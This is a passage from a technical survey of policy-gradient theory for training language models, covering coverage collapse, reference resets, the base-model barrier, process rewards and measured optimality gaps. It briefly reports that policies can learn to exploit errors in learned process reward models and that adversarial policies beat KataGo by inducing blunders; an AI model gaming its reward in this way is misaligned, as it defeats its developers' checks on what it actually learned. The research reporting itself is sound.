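Easy examples help in the same way that starting states near the reward helped in the 602-state chain. A lookup table would have to learn each state of that chain separately, but the attention model uses the same weights at every step, so what it learns near the end also applies to earlier steps. Sharing parameters makes learning easier in this task, although it created traps in the log-linear bandits.

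Ran-Milo and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters, on systems of arithmetic equations. The reward depended on the final answer and its format. After training only on problems of difficulty 15, the model solved 52.9% of test problems at that level. After training on an even mix of levels 1 to 15, it solved 96.2%. It still solved 91.6% after training on a mix of levels 1 to 10, which included no problems as hard as the test problems. In a smaller experiment, a model pretrained on easier versions of the task solved 43% after training only on hard problems and 85% after training on the full mix.

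Easy examples still helped in a control experiment that fixed the number of difficulty levels and the share of the hardest problems. But training only on very easy problems also failed to prepare the model for hard ones. The score of 52.9% alone does not show whether the model learned nothing from training on hard problems, as in the theorem, or only learned less.

In a version where the relevant equations formed a single chain, another language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions from the trained model as tracing the chain backward from the question and then computing the values in order. This supports the prediction that training favors an efficient method, although the theorem does not cover this network or its training algorithm.

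### How the assumptions compare with ordinary training

The PPO baseline of Alfano and colleagues is typical of current practice. It estimates advantages from sampled runs and a learned value function, and updates the network on small batches with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts each parameter's step using its recent gradients. The table compares such training, and the training of large models, with the conditions in the theorems. "Violated" means the standard procedure breaks the condition, and "unknown" means the procedure alone is not enough to determine whether the condition holds.

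| Condition | In the theorems | In ordinary training | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | Grows as the sixth power of the number of updates (lazy training, NPG and PPO variant), or is infinite (mean-field) | Finite and fixed in advance | Infinite width is violated; the finite requirement is unknown because its constant is unspecified |
| Depth | One hidden layer or one attention layer | Many layers in large models | Violated |
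| Movement of features | Features stay near their initial values (lazy training), or neurons of every kind remain available (mean-field) | Features can move freely | Unknown for lazy training; violated for mean-field, because a finite network cannot contain every kind of neuron |
| Critic accuracy | Small error at every update | Estimates from limited samples; GRPO has no learned critic | Unknown with a critic; the condition does not apply to GRPO |
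| Coverage | The current policy or the training data cover what the optimal policy does | Data mostly come from the current policy | Unknown |
| Optimizer | Exact gradients, natural gradients or a separate regression for each update | Adam on PPO's clipped objective | Violated |
| Number of steps | Infinitely many tiny steps, or many fitting steps per update | A limited number of finite steps, with a few passes over each batch | Tiny steps are violated; the finite requirement is unknown because its constant is unspecified |

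These conditions are sufficient, not necessary, so violating one does not prove that training will fail.

The theorem for general function classes has no conditions on width, depth or how far the features move during training, and it holds for any optimizer that makes the regression error small. It does not cover ordinary PPO, which never fits the regression target that the theorem requires. Even for an algorithm that does fit this target, the theorem's conditions are hard to check, because the target contains the true Q-values, which can only be estimated, and the coverage constants depend on which states an unknown optimal policy would visit.

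## When can policy gradients make a pretrained language model optimal?

Reinforcement learning for language models starts from a pretrained base model that is already fairly competent. Most of the theorems so far make little use of that competence. Some assume a uniform initial policy, and others contain a constant, such as the best action's lowest probability during training, that a good start does not control. A uniform start would be hopeless for text, because even with only 32 possible tokens (the words or word pieces a model outputs one at a time), each 128-token response would have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹³.

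In two theories from 2026, the amount of training needed depends instead on how often the base model already produces a correct response. A capable base model can make training efficient, but only with suitable updates. On prompts that the base model almost never answers correctly, training may need exponentially many attempts.

### Response coverage and best-of-N sampling

Both theories treat post-training as a contextual bandit, in which the policy sees a prompt x (the context), produces a complete response y (the action), and then receives a reward r(x,y). The policy does not affect which prompts arrive, so the distribution mismatch coefficient is 1. The problem is difficult because of the number of possible responses.

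Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure the quality of a base model by its response coverage:

C = E[ 1 / π(best responses to x | x) ]

The expectation is over prompts, and the fraction is the average number of samples needed to get one best response. Smaller values are better. If a model finds a best response to one prompt half the time and to another 1% of the time, its coverage C is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. A single prompt that the model can never answer optimally makes C infinite.

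Coverage determines how well best-of-N sampling works. This method draws N responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. The chance that it misses every best response is at most C/N. If the base model gives a best response with probability 1/6 on every prompt, 26 samples are enough to find one 99% of the time. But best-of-N has to draw N responses for each new prompt, whereas training should make a single sample good enough.

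Huang and colleagues call an algorithm coverage-preserving if it comes within ε of the optimal reward using a number of samples and gradient steps polynomial in C, 1/ε and the complexity of the policy class. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an algorithm can learn from little reward data without good coverage, but that coverage sets a lower limit on the running time of any algorithm that accesses the base model by sampling from it.

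### How training can lose the best response

REINFORCE is not coverage-preserving, even with exact gradients and a separate parameter for every response. Huang and colleagues prove this with the following single-prompt construction, given here for a target accuracy of ε = 0.01.

| Response | Reward | Base model's probability | First gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 | +0.085 |
| Second best | 0.97 | 1/3 | +0.160 |
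| Each of 100 others | 0 | 0.005 | −0.002 |

The second-best response is initially twice as likely as the best one, so its parameter rises almost twice as fast. The same effect made the best arm rarer in the earlier three-armed bandit, but here the best response starts with a substantial probability.

The effect is severe because there are a hundred worthless responses. Each is so rare that its parameter barely falls, so they lose probability mainly because the second-best response gains it. Let b be the total probability of the worthless responses, p that of the best response and q that of the second best. If the two good responses had the same reward and the worthless ones were extremely numerous, small gradient steps would keep b/p − b/q constant at its starting value of 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. As the second-best response takes over, b/q goes to zero, so p approaches two thirds of b and the best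 response disappears along with the worthless ones. By the time b has fallen from 50% to 1%, the expected reward has risen from 0.49 to about 0.96, and the best response's probability has fallen from 17% to about 0.7%.

The best response's small reward advantage eventually reverses this, but by then its gradient may be minute. Huang and colleagues call the effect coverage collapse. Their theorem covers every ε up to 1/64 and every step size η up to 1/5, with or without a KL penalty toward the base model. If the policy is within ε of the optimum from step T onward, then coverage was at some earlier point at least

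exp(1/(4√ε)) / 7

and T is at least exp(1/(4√ε))/(630η√ε). Without the penalty, T is also at least 2 exp(1/(16ε))/(315η). The expected reward rises throughout the collapse.

These lower bounds are large only at high accuracy. With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, neither exceeds 17 steps. At ε = 0.001, training needs at least about 4 × 10²⁵ steps without the penalty and about 680 with it. At ε = 0.0001, even the penalized version needs more than 5 × 10¹⁰ steps, and the best response's probability falls below one in ten billion along the way. The policy eventually converges, as softmax policy gradient always does in a bandit. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) proves a similar limit result for a method that trains a model on its own responses, weighted by reward, and finds that learning proceeds on two time scales.

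A KL penalty toward the base model, which has good coverage, counteracts the collapse, but a strong penalty also changes the optimum, as in the earlier two-armed example. For the penalized optimum to come within ε of the highest reward here, the penalty weight β can be at most about 2.2ε. With ε = 0.01, a thousandfold drop in the best response's probability then adds only about 0.15 to its effective reward. As with an entropy penalty, the gradient also multiplies this bonus by the response's current probability.

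### Resetting the reference

The remedy is to use a strong penalty and, in each round of training, maximize the penalized reward with the latest policy as the reference. Each exact round is one tabular NPG step of size 1/β, so it raises the probability of the best response relative to all the others. After t exact rounds, the expected reward is within (β log C)/t of the optimum.

In the example above, a penalty of β = 1 with a fixed reference gives an expected reward of 0.71 and raises the best response's probability to 25%. Ten exact rounds with resets raise the reward to 0.98 and that probability to 40%. After 47 rounds, the policy is within 0.01 of the optimum.

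A single round with penalty β = 1/47 has exactly the same optimum as those 47 rounds, so the resets change only the path, dividing it into easy problems. Each round is easy because the strong penalty keeps the new target close to the current policy, so every response that matters for the next round is common enough to have a non-negligible gradient.

Real algorithms solve each round only approximately, and errors accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that T rounds bring the reward within β log(2C)/T of the optimum if the KL divergence between each new policy and its exact target is at most

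1 / (64 C T² log(eT))

For most prompts, every intermediate policy also produces a best response at least half as often as the base model does. With C = 6, β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 249 rounds, each meeting a strict tolerance of about 6 × 10⁻⁹. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps per round.

For softmax-linear policies, a PPO variant with resets and no clipping reaches this accuracy in at most on the order of CB³/ε³ gradient steps, up to logarithmic factors, where B is the length of the longest feature vector times the length of the reward's weight vector. Halving ε multiplies this bound by eight, whereas the bound for REINFORCE grows exponentially. Similar guarantees hold for methods that fit the change in each response's log-probability to its reward, including a simplified version of the method used to train the Kimi language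 models. Clipping limits the noise from large probability ratios, but it is not known whether it can preserve coverage without a KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues also ran both methods with exact gradients on a milder instance, with rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0 and a probability of 1/16 for the best response. REINFORCE with a weak penalty took 7,364 steps to reach a reward of 0.99. With a strong penalty, reaching that reward took 2,911 steps with a reset every 100 steps and 520 with a reset every 10. The speedup is substantial but far from exponential, as expected at this accuracy.

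Some developers already reset the reference, for a related reason. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that the KL term can come to dominate the loss as training proceeds, which shrinks the updates, so its recipe periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarts the optimizer. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares k resets with a single penalty that is k times weaker. The two methods scored similarly on the learned reward model used in training, as expected from their shared optimum. But resets gave a significantly higher true reward, so the training path affected the outcome in practice too. However, that experiment concerns a flawed reward model and does not test whether resets prevent coverage collapse.

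### What the coverage theory leaves out

The bounds on gradient steps require a log-linear policy over complete responses, with fixed features and a reward that is exactly linear in those features. This setup models training only a last layer on top of a frozen network. It ensures that the policy class contains the exact target of every round, which isn't guaranteed for a deep network. The theory also treats a response as one unit and covers a single exchange, so it doesn't describe agents that act over many turns.

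The collapse requires a response that is nearly as good as the best one. If every response to a prompt is either right or wrong, the probability of a best response equals the expected reward on that prompt, so one cannot fall while the other rises. Graded rewards, such as reward-model scores or partial credit for code, allow the collapse within a single prompt.

Even with right-or-wrong rewards, coverage can get worse across prompts that share parameters. Suppose training raises the success rate on one prompt from 50% to 90% but lowers it on another from 10% to 1%. The average reward rises from 0.30 to 0.455, but coverage worsens from 6 to about 51.

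### When the base model almost never succeeds

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study a model that produces its response token by token and receives a right-or-wrong reward. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which is N tokens long and uses a vocabulary of k tokens. The score of each possible next token is w·φ, where w contains the trained weights and the fixed features φ depend on the prompt and the response so far.

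The margin assumption is that a single weight vector of length 1 could solve every prompt. At each position, if all earlier tokens are correct, this vector gives the correct next token a score at least γ above every other token's. The feature vectors have length at most 1. A larger γ makes the problem easier.

The algorithm resembles REINFORCE, but it draws responses from a separate behavior policy and doesn't correct for the difference. A wrong response has reward 0 and produces no update, so the algorithm learns only from correct responses, which it treats as supervised training examples. The loss on these examples is convex in w, so the proof can use standard convex optimization instead of dealing with a non-concave objective. The base model supplies the samples, so the analysis can even start from w = 0. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also analyze the version that samples from the current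 policy, which behaves similarly but has a slower guaranteed rate.

Suppose that on a share s of prompts, the behavior policy always gives the correct response a probability of at least α. On those prompts, the trained model's average probability of answering correctly reaches 1 − ε after about

1 / (sαγ²ε)

iterations, up to logarithmic factors. With s = 0.5, α = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this is 400,000. Under a uniform behavior policy, α is k⁻ᴺ and the count is astronomical.

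The cost of a low average error over all prompts depends on the hardest ones. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile Q(ε) as the value that the base model's probability of the correct response exceeds on all but a share ε of prompts. An algorithm that makes several attempts per prompt needs about

( 1/Q(ε) + 1/ε ) / γ²

checks of the reward, with 1/Q(ε) capped at kᴺ. If the base model does no better than chance on 5% of prompts, pushing the average error well below 5% can take on the order of kᴺ checks.

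They call this the base-model barrier and prove that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. More pretraining doesn't easily get around it either. For some distributions of prompts, no pretraining method can raise Q(ε) above k⁻ᴺ without at least about 1/(γ²ε) labeled examples. With slightly more than that, supervised training alone already achieves an error of about ε, so outcome rewards add little in these cases.

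The lower bounds apply to features and prompts chosen to make learning as hard as possible. They do not rule out problems in which skills learned on easy prompts make hard prompts solvable, as happened in the chain-following task that Ran-Milo and colleagues analyzed.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested the barrier with a synthetic task that has 32 clusters of prompts, 32 possible tokens and responses of 128 tokens. After pretraining, the model's probability of the correct response was below 10⁻¹² for four clusters. They then trained it with outcome rewards for 4,000 steps on batches of 1,024 samples. It made no progress on those four clusters but improved on clusters with higher initial probabilities. At the initial probabilities, the chance of sampling at least one correct response for the four clusters during the run was less than one in a million.

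Their evidence from a real language model is weaker. They sampled 64 answers to each of 500 math problems from Qwen3-8B-Base and from Qwen3-8B, its post-trained version. The post-trained model had higher likelihood quantiles overall, but both models had an estimated success rate of zero on their hardest problems. However, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 64 attempts more than half the time, so these estimates cannot distinguish difficult problems from impossible ones. Experiments that compare the two kinds of models over many more attempts provide a better test.

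### Rewards for intermediate steps

An outcome reward depends only on whether the complete response is correct, while a process reward also evaluates the intermediate steps. In the version of process reward that Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu analyze, the learner can check after each token whether the response is correct so far.

Process rewards let the model search for the correct response one token at a time instead of guessing the whole response at once. With k = 10 and N = 20, uniform guessing takes about 10²⁰ attempts to find the correct response with outcome rewards, but at most about 10 per token, or 200 in total, with process rewards. In general, the worst-case number of checks falls from the order of kᴺ/γ² to Nk/γ², plus a term of 1/(γ²ε) in both cases.

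Process rewards also make the requirement on the base model much weaker. The model only needs a reasonable probability of producing each correct next token after a correct beginning, rather than a whole correct response. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.9 produces a correct 128-token response about once in 720,000 attempts. With process rewards, it needs about 142 checks to find one. In the synthetic experiment, process rewards raised the average probability of a correct response on the four hardest clusters, and test error kept falling after the point where it leveled off with outcome rewards.

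The theorem assumes the process rewards are always right. *VeriGate* (2026), which adds step-level feedback to GRPO, points out that process reward models are themselves learned, so they can be biased or poorly calibrated, and a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes. Such errors could also change which policy is optimal. Also, most real prompts have many correct responses, and a partial solution may be neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

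Even so, imperfect process rewards can help. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained a language model to analyze data. With outcome rewards alone, the reward stopped rising after 200 steps, as the policy's entropy fell to about 0.12. With process-supervised rewards, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. The model could already solve some of these tasks, so the result does not show that process rewards overcome the base-model barrier.

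### How large a step is safe?

Good coverage is not enough if the updates are too large. In *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, Suk and Duan (2026) analyze right-or-wrong rewards without assuming linear scores. They assume only that the gradient of each response's log-probability has bounded length and changes smoothly with the parameters.

For a given prompt, let J be the probability of a correct response. Let g⁺ be the average gradient of the log-probability over correct responses, and g⁻ the same average over incorrect ones. Suk and Duan call g⁺ − g⁻ the gradient gap. The policy gradient is

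∇J = J(1−J)(g⁺ − g⁻)

The gap gives the direction of improvement, and the factor J(1−J) makes the gradient small when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

Suppose an update moves the parameters a distance η in some direction, and let m be the component of the gradient gap along that direction. The log-odds of success, log(J/(1−J)), then change by mη, with an error of at most (L + 8G²)η². Here G bounds the length of the log-probability gradients and L bounds how quickly they change. If m is positive and η is no larger than either m/(2(L + 8G²)) or 1/(2√L), the update raises the log-odds by at least mη/2. If every update meets these conditions, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% by the time the sum of mη over all updates reaches about 8.8.

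Larger steps can make the policy worse even if every update points in the right direction. Suk and Duan construct a problem in which constant steps above 60m/(L + G²), up to a certain limit, lower the success rate at every update until it approaches zero. In a language model, the likely cause is the great variety of wrong answers. An update that lowers their average log-probability can still make a few of them much more likely, and this second-order effect grows with the square of the step size. The two thresholds have the same form, but their constants differ by a factor of several hundred, so the theory does not determine the critical step size precisely.

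An analysis at the level of tokens adds the length of the response. Near a perfect success rate, the safe step shrinks roughly in proportion to

m(1−J) / length

GRPO divides by length and by the standard deviation of the rewards, so its effective step is proportional to m√(J(1−J))/length. This step scales correctly with length but becomes too large relative to the safe step as the model improves. The ratio of the two steps is three times as large at a success rate of 90% as at 50%, and ten times as large at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why the success rate can level off below 100% when training uses a fixed learning rate.

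They also estimated the gradient gap during three GRPO runs that trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose with the accumulated value of mη roughly as predicted. They did not test the threshold at which training collapses, and their estimate of the gap relied on the measured success rate. The theorem also takes the alignment of the updates as given. If the sum of mη stays bounded, the success rate can stall below 100%, and the analysis does not guarantee that a real run will avoid this, especially when one update has to work for many different prompts.

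### What a training run could measure

With right-or-wrong rewards, developers can estimate the base model's success rate on each prompt by sampling. The average that defines response coverage is hard to estimate because the rarest successes dominate it, but the share of prompts with a success rate above some α is easier to estimate. If 64 attempts at a prompt all fail, its success rate is probably below 4.6%, and a lower bound would need proportionally more samples. With graded rewards, developers may not know the highest possible reward, so they cannot tell whether any sampled response is optimal.

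Developers could also check for coverage collapse directly. Before training, they could save the highest-scoring responses from a large best-of-N search. During training, they could compute the current model's probabilities for those responses, which requires no further sampling. A steady fall in these probabilities while the average reward rises would be a warning sign, although the model might have moved to a different wording of the same answer. With right-or-wrong rewards, developers could look for the same problem by tracking the success rate on each prompt, which does not depend on how the answer is worded.

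In training with resets, when a round reaches its exact target, the difference between any two responses' changes in log-probability, multiplied by β, equals the difference between their rewards, provided both responses are to the same prompt. Developers can measure how far a new policy departs from this equality on sampled pairs. However, an error as small as 6 × 10⁻⁹ would be hard to verify from samples, and the largest errors may occur on responses that are never sampled.

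The step-size conditions are only partly measurable. A batch with both correct and incorrect responses gives an estimate of the gradient gap, but the constants G and L are worst-case bounds over all responses and parameter settings. The margin and linear-reward assumptions are even harder to apply because they require fixed features, and training all of a network's weights changes its features.

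## How close to optimal are trained agents in practice?

The convergence theorems describe how far a policy's value falls short of V⋆, but for most trained agents nobody knows V⋆. Researchers can compute it when a problem is small enough to list every state. For larger problems, they can sometimes prove that an agent is not optimal by finding a policy that does better.

### Games small enough to solve exactly

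*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) introduces BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic MDPs from common benchmarks. It contains 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen video games and 33 MiniGrid gridworlds. A program listed every state of each MDP, up to tens of millions, so the highest possible return can be computed exactly. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps, and some were cut short because the full game would have too many states.

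Within five million steps, PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 MDPs (61%). DQN (deep Q-network), which uses a neural network to learn Q-values and is not a policy-gradient method, found one in 117 (75%) within the same limit. Neither succeeded in 36 of the MDPs, though more training might have solved some of these. However, short deterministic episodes are easier than most real tasks, because an agent that always starts in the same state only has to find one good sequence of actions.

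Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the number of steps PPO needed with several theoretical bounds. In the table, S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the episode length. The third column gives the median factor by which each bound differed from the actual number of steps, and the last column shows how often the bound correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed.

| Bound | Rank correlation with PPO | Median error factor | Correct predictions |
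|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case, about T·Aᵀ/2 | 0.24 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | 63% |
| Time for random actions to cover every state and action | 0.35 | 6.3 × 10⁶ | 72% |
| Planning window (how far ahead rewards matter) | 0.69 | 1.1 × 10⁵ | 75% |
| Strategic exploration, S·A·T | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |

Always predicting success would be right in 61% of cases, so the worst-case bound is almost useless here. These bounds all apply to algorithms other than PPO, and the comparison tests whether the features that make a problem hard for those algorithms also make it hard for PPO.

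### The effective horizon

A surprising pattern in BRIDGE led to the idea of the effective horizon. In 104 of the 155 MDPs, an agent acts optimally if it always picks the action with the highest Q-value under the uniformly random policy, so one step of policy iteration from that policy is enough. PPO solved 80 of these 104 MDPs (77%) but only 15 of the other 51 (29%). One step is not enough on the chain where softmax policy gradient takes more than exponential time.

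Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), to exploit the pattern. At each time step, GORP tries every sequence of k actions and completes each one m times with random actions. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return and moves on to the next time step. The total number of steps is

T²Aᵏm = T²Aᴴ,  with H = k + log m / log A

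The effective horizon is the smallest H at which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. If only one sequence of actions earns any reward, H is about the episode length T, and the problem is as hard as the worst case. If every optimal action earns a reward, H barely depends on T, even when all the rewards arrive at the end of the episode.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ training steps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million. This is still more than a hundred times what PPO and DQN needed, which was fewer than 1.5 million training steps each.

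A pretrained policy can take the place of the random one in this definition. On 82 of the MDPs, the resulting bounds accurately predicted how much pretraining changed the number of steps PPO needed. This agrees with the coverage theory for language models, in which the starting policy largely determines how hard training is. Predictions about the effect of adding intermediate rewards were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The measure also ignores generalization between similar states, and calculating it requires the full table of states, so developers cannot use it to predict whether training will succeed on a large problem.

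In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness to the same 155 problems by giving each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. PPO solved 96 and DQN solved 76. They tested every 10,000 steps and counted a problem as solved if the average return over 100 episodes reached the optimum in any test, so some slightly suboptimal policies may have passed by luck. GORP solved only 26, but a version that estimates the random policy's Q-values with a neural network solved 69. It solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve.

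PPO can improve an agent without following the gradient closely. *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, first posted in 2018) measured the gradient estimates of agents learning simulated robotics tasks. With the usual number of samples, the estimates were often only weakly correlated with the true gradient, although the agents kept improving.

### Superhuman play that is far from optimal

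Nobody can compute optimal play for Go, but losing to a weak opponent still shows that a strong program is not playing optimally. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against KataGo, a leading Go program, and the adversaries won more than 97% of their games against it at superhuman settings. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's help.

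Under the usual scoring, Go has no draws, so one color wins with perfect play. An optimal player would win every game with that color. If the players took each color equally often, it would therefore lose at most half of its games, but KataGo lost far more than half.

KataGo learns by self-play and uses tree search, so this is not a direct test of policy gradients, but it illustrates the coverage condition in the theorems. A policy can be excellent in the positions it trains on and poor elsewhere, and self-play probably seldom reaches the positions that the adversaries create. Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness remained in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack.

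### What the base model can already solve

Comparing a trained language model with its base model can show that the trained model is not optimal. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled responses is correct, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. The tests covered mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and the models included Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

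The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models generally overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. The next table follows one GRPO run that trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition mathematics problems, with all figures given as percentages.

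| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

When answers are graded right or wrong, pass@1 is the expected reward. The base model solved 67.2% of the training problems within 256 attempts, so a policy that always gave those correct responses would earn at least 0.672. After 450 steps, the trained policy earned 0.425 on the same problems, at least 0.247 below the optimum. Its reward was still rising, so this does not show where a longer run would end. PPO and four other algorithms gave results similar to GRPO's, each with a pass@1 on the test problems more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

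The fall in pass@256 is a different matter, because expected reward does not depend on variety. An optimal policy may give the same response every time, in which case its pass@256 equals its pass@1. Pass@256 also depends mostly on problems with low success rates. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1−p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.1%, this falls to 23%. A problem can therefore stop counting as solved under pass@256 even though the model still has some chance of solving it.

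The fall on the training problems, about 58 of 2,000, suggests that the run departed from the tabular theory. With exact gradients and separate parameters for each prompt, the success rate on a prompt never goes down. If the fall is real, it must come from shared parameters, sampling noise or an update that differs from the exact gradient. There are small exceptions to the decline elsewhere. On the MATH500 benchmark, for example, pass@256 rose from 96.2% to 97.2% after 150 steps before falling to 95.4%.

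### Does training find new solutions?

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes the base model's existing solutions more likely and doesn't add new ones. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 in repeated attempts. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for lucky answers. They used another language model to check the reasoning and counted a response only if its reasoning and answer were both correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had also checked reasoning by hand, and they found at least one response with correct reasoning for 24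 of 25 of the hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The training reward depends only on the final answer, so lucky correct answers count fully toward how close training came to its optimum, whatever they imply about reasoning. The objection therefore doesn't close the gap of 0.247.

Wen and colleagues also argue that GRPO makes correct reasoning more likely at every update. They assume that correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, and prove that correct reasoning then has a positive average advantage. But under a softmax, an action with a positive advantage can still become less likely, as in the three-armed bandit. Suppose that one flawed response that reaches the right answer by luck has probability 0.4, a hundred well-reasoned right responses share 0.3 equally, and a hundred wrong responses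 share the remaining 0.3. If each response has its own parameter, the lucky response gains probability so quickly that the total probability of correct reasoning initially falls.

Other evidence suggests that longer or different training can widen coverage. ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, using a KL penalty and periodic resets. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), ProRL uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities.

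Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that pass@1024 can rise or fall after RL training. After a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters was trained with GRPO on mathematics, its pass@1 on BoxNet, a task that its base model rarely solved, rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and its pass@1024 rose from 34% to 51%. The most common pattern, however, especially in mathematics, was a higher pass@1 with a lower pass@1024.

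Cheng and colleagues explain both outcomes with a model that first selects a strategy and then carries it out. Training on some problems changes how likely the model is to select each strategy on others. Coverage grows if training makes a rare but valid strategy more likely, and shrinks if training suppresses every strategy that works on a problem. An increase in pass@1024 therefore doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy.

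Small samples can't show that the base model lacks a strategy either. In the same study, 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that was absent from 16 base-model responses to the same question. But a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 responses. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) sampled a small Qwen base model 64 times on each of 29 GSM8K problems that the model had failed before training and solved afterwards. The base model solved all 29 at least once.

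Help from a stronger model can overcome the limits of the base model's own attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the learner guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond what it can solve. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The result is consistent with the base-model barrier, because the new solutions don't have to come from the base model.

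### Sampling better without training

If training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, better sampling from the base model might achieve the same result. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from a sharpened distribution, where each complete response's probability is proportional to its original probability raised to a power α. With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Their algorithm repeatedly regenerates a response from a random point onward and uses the likelihoods of the old and new versions to decide which to keep.

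This method uses no rewards or training, yet Karan and Du report that it nearly matched GRPO on MATH500 and beat it on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside GRPO's training domain. It can only work where the base model tends to give correct responses higher probabilities. Even where the two methods perform similarly, both could be far below the highest possible reward.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested the sampler on Qwen3-4B-Base and found a larger gap. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that were correct.

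| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 71.1 | 10.0 | 9.6 |
| Sharpened sampling | 73.5 | 9.6 | 13.8 |
| GRPO-trained model | 84.4 | 23.1 | 22.9 |

Responses were limited to 8,192 tokens, and sharpening raised the share of AIME responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%. A different limit might therefore improve the sampler's results.

They also combined the two models. The base model wrote the response, except at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models disagreed about the most likely next token. At those positions, they used the trained model's choice. On 120 AIME problems, this raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. With 256 attempts, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%. A policy can therefore reach about this level of reward without the trained model's narrower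 coverage.

### Reward curves that level off

When the reward stops rising, it is tempting to conclude that training has reached the optimum. Khatri and colleagues studied such curves in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on mathematics with a model of 8 billion parameters. They fitted the reward R after an amount of compute C with

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

Here R₀ is the initial reward, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which a run has made half its total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. With B = 2, a run makes 90% of its total gain by 3C_mid. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run closely predicted the rest of that run, up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

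The reward ceiling, A, depends on the training recipe. The software that generates responses and the software that trains the model compute slightly different token probabilities because of small numerical differences. Using 32-bit precision in the final layer reduced this mismatch and raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The model and the problems were the same, so 0.52 was not the highest attainable reward. Larger batches and longer responses also raised the ceiling.

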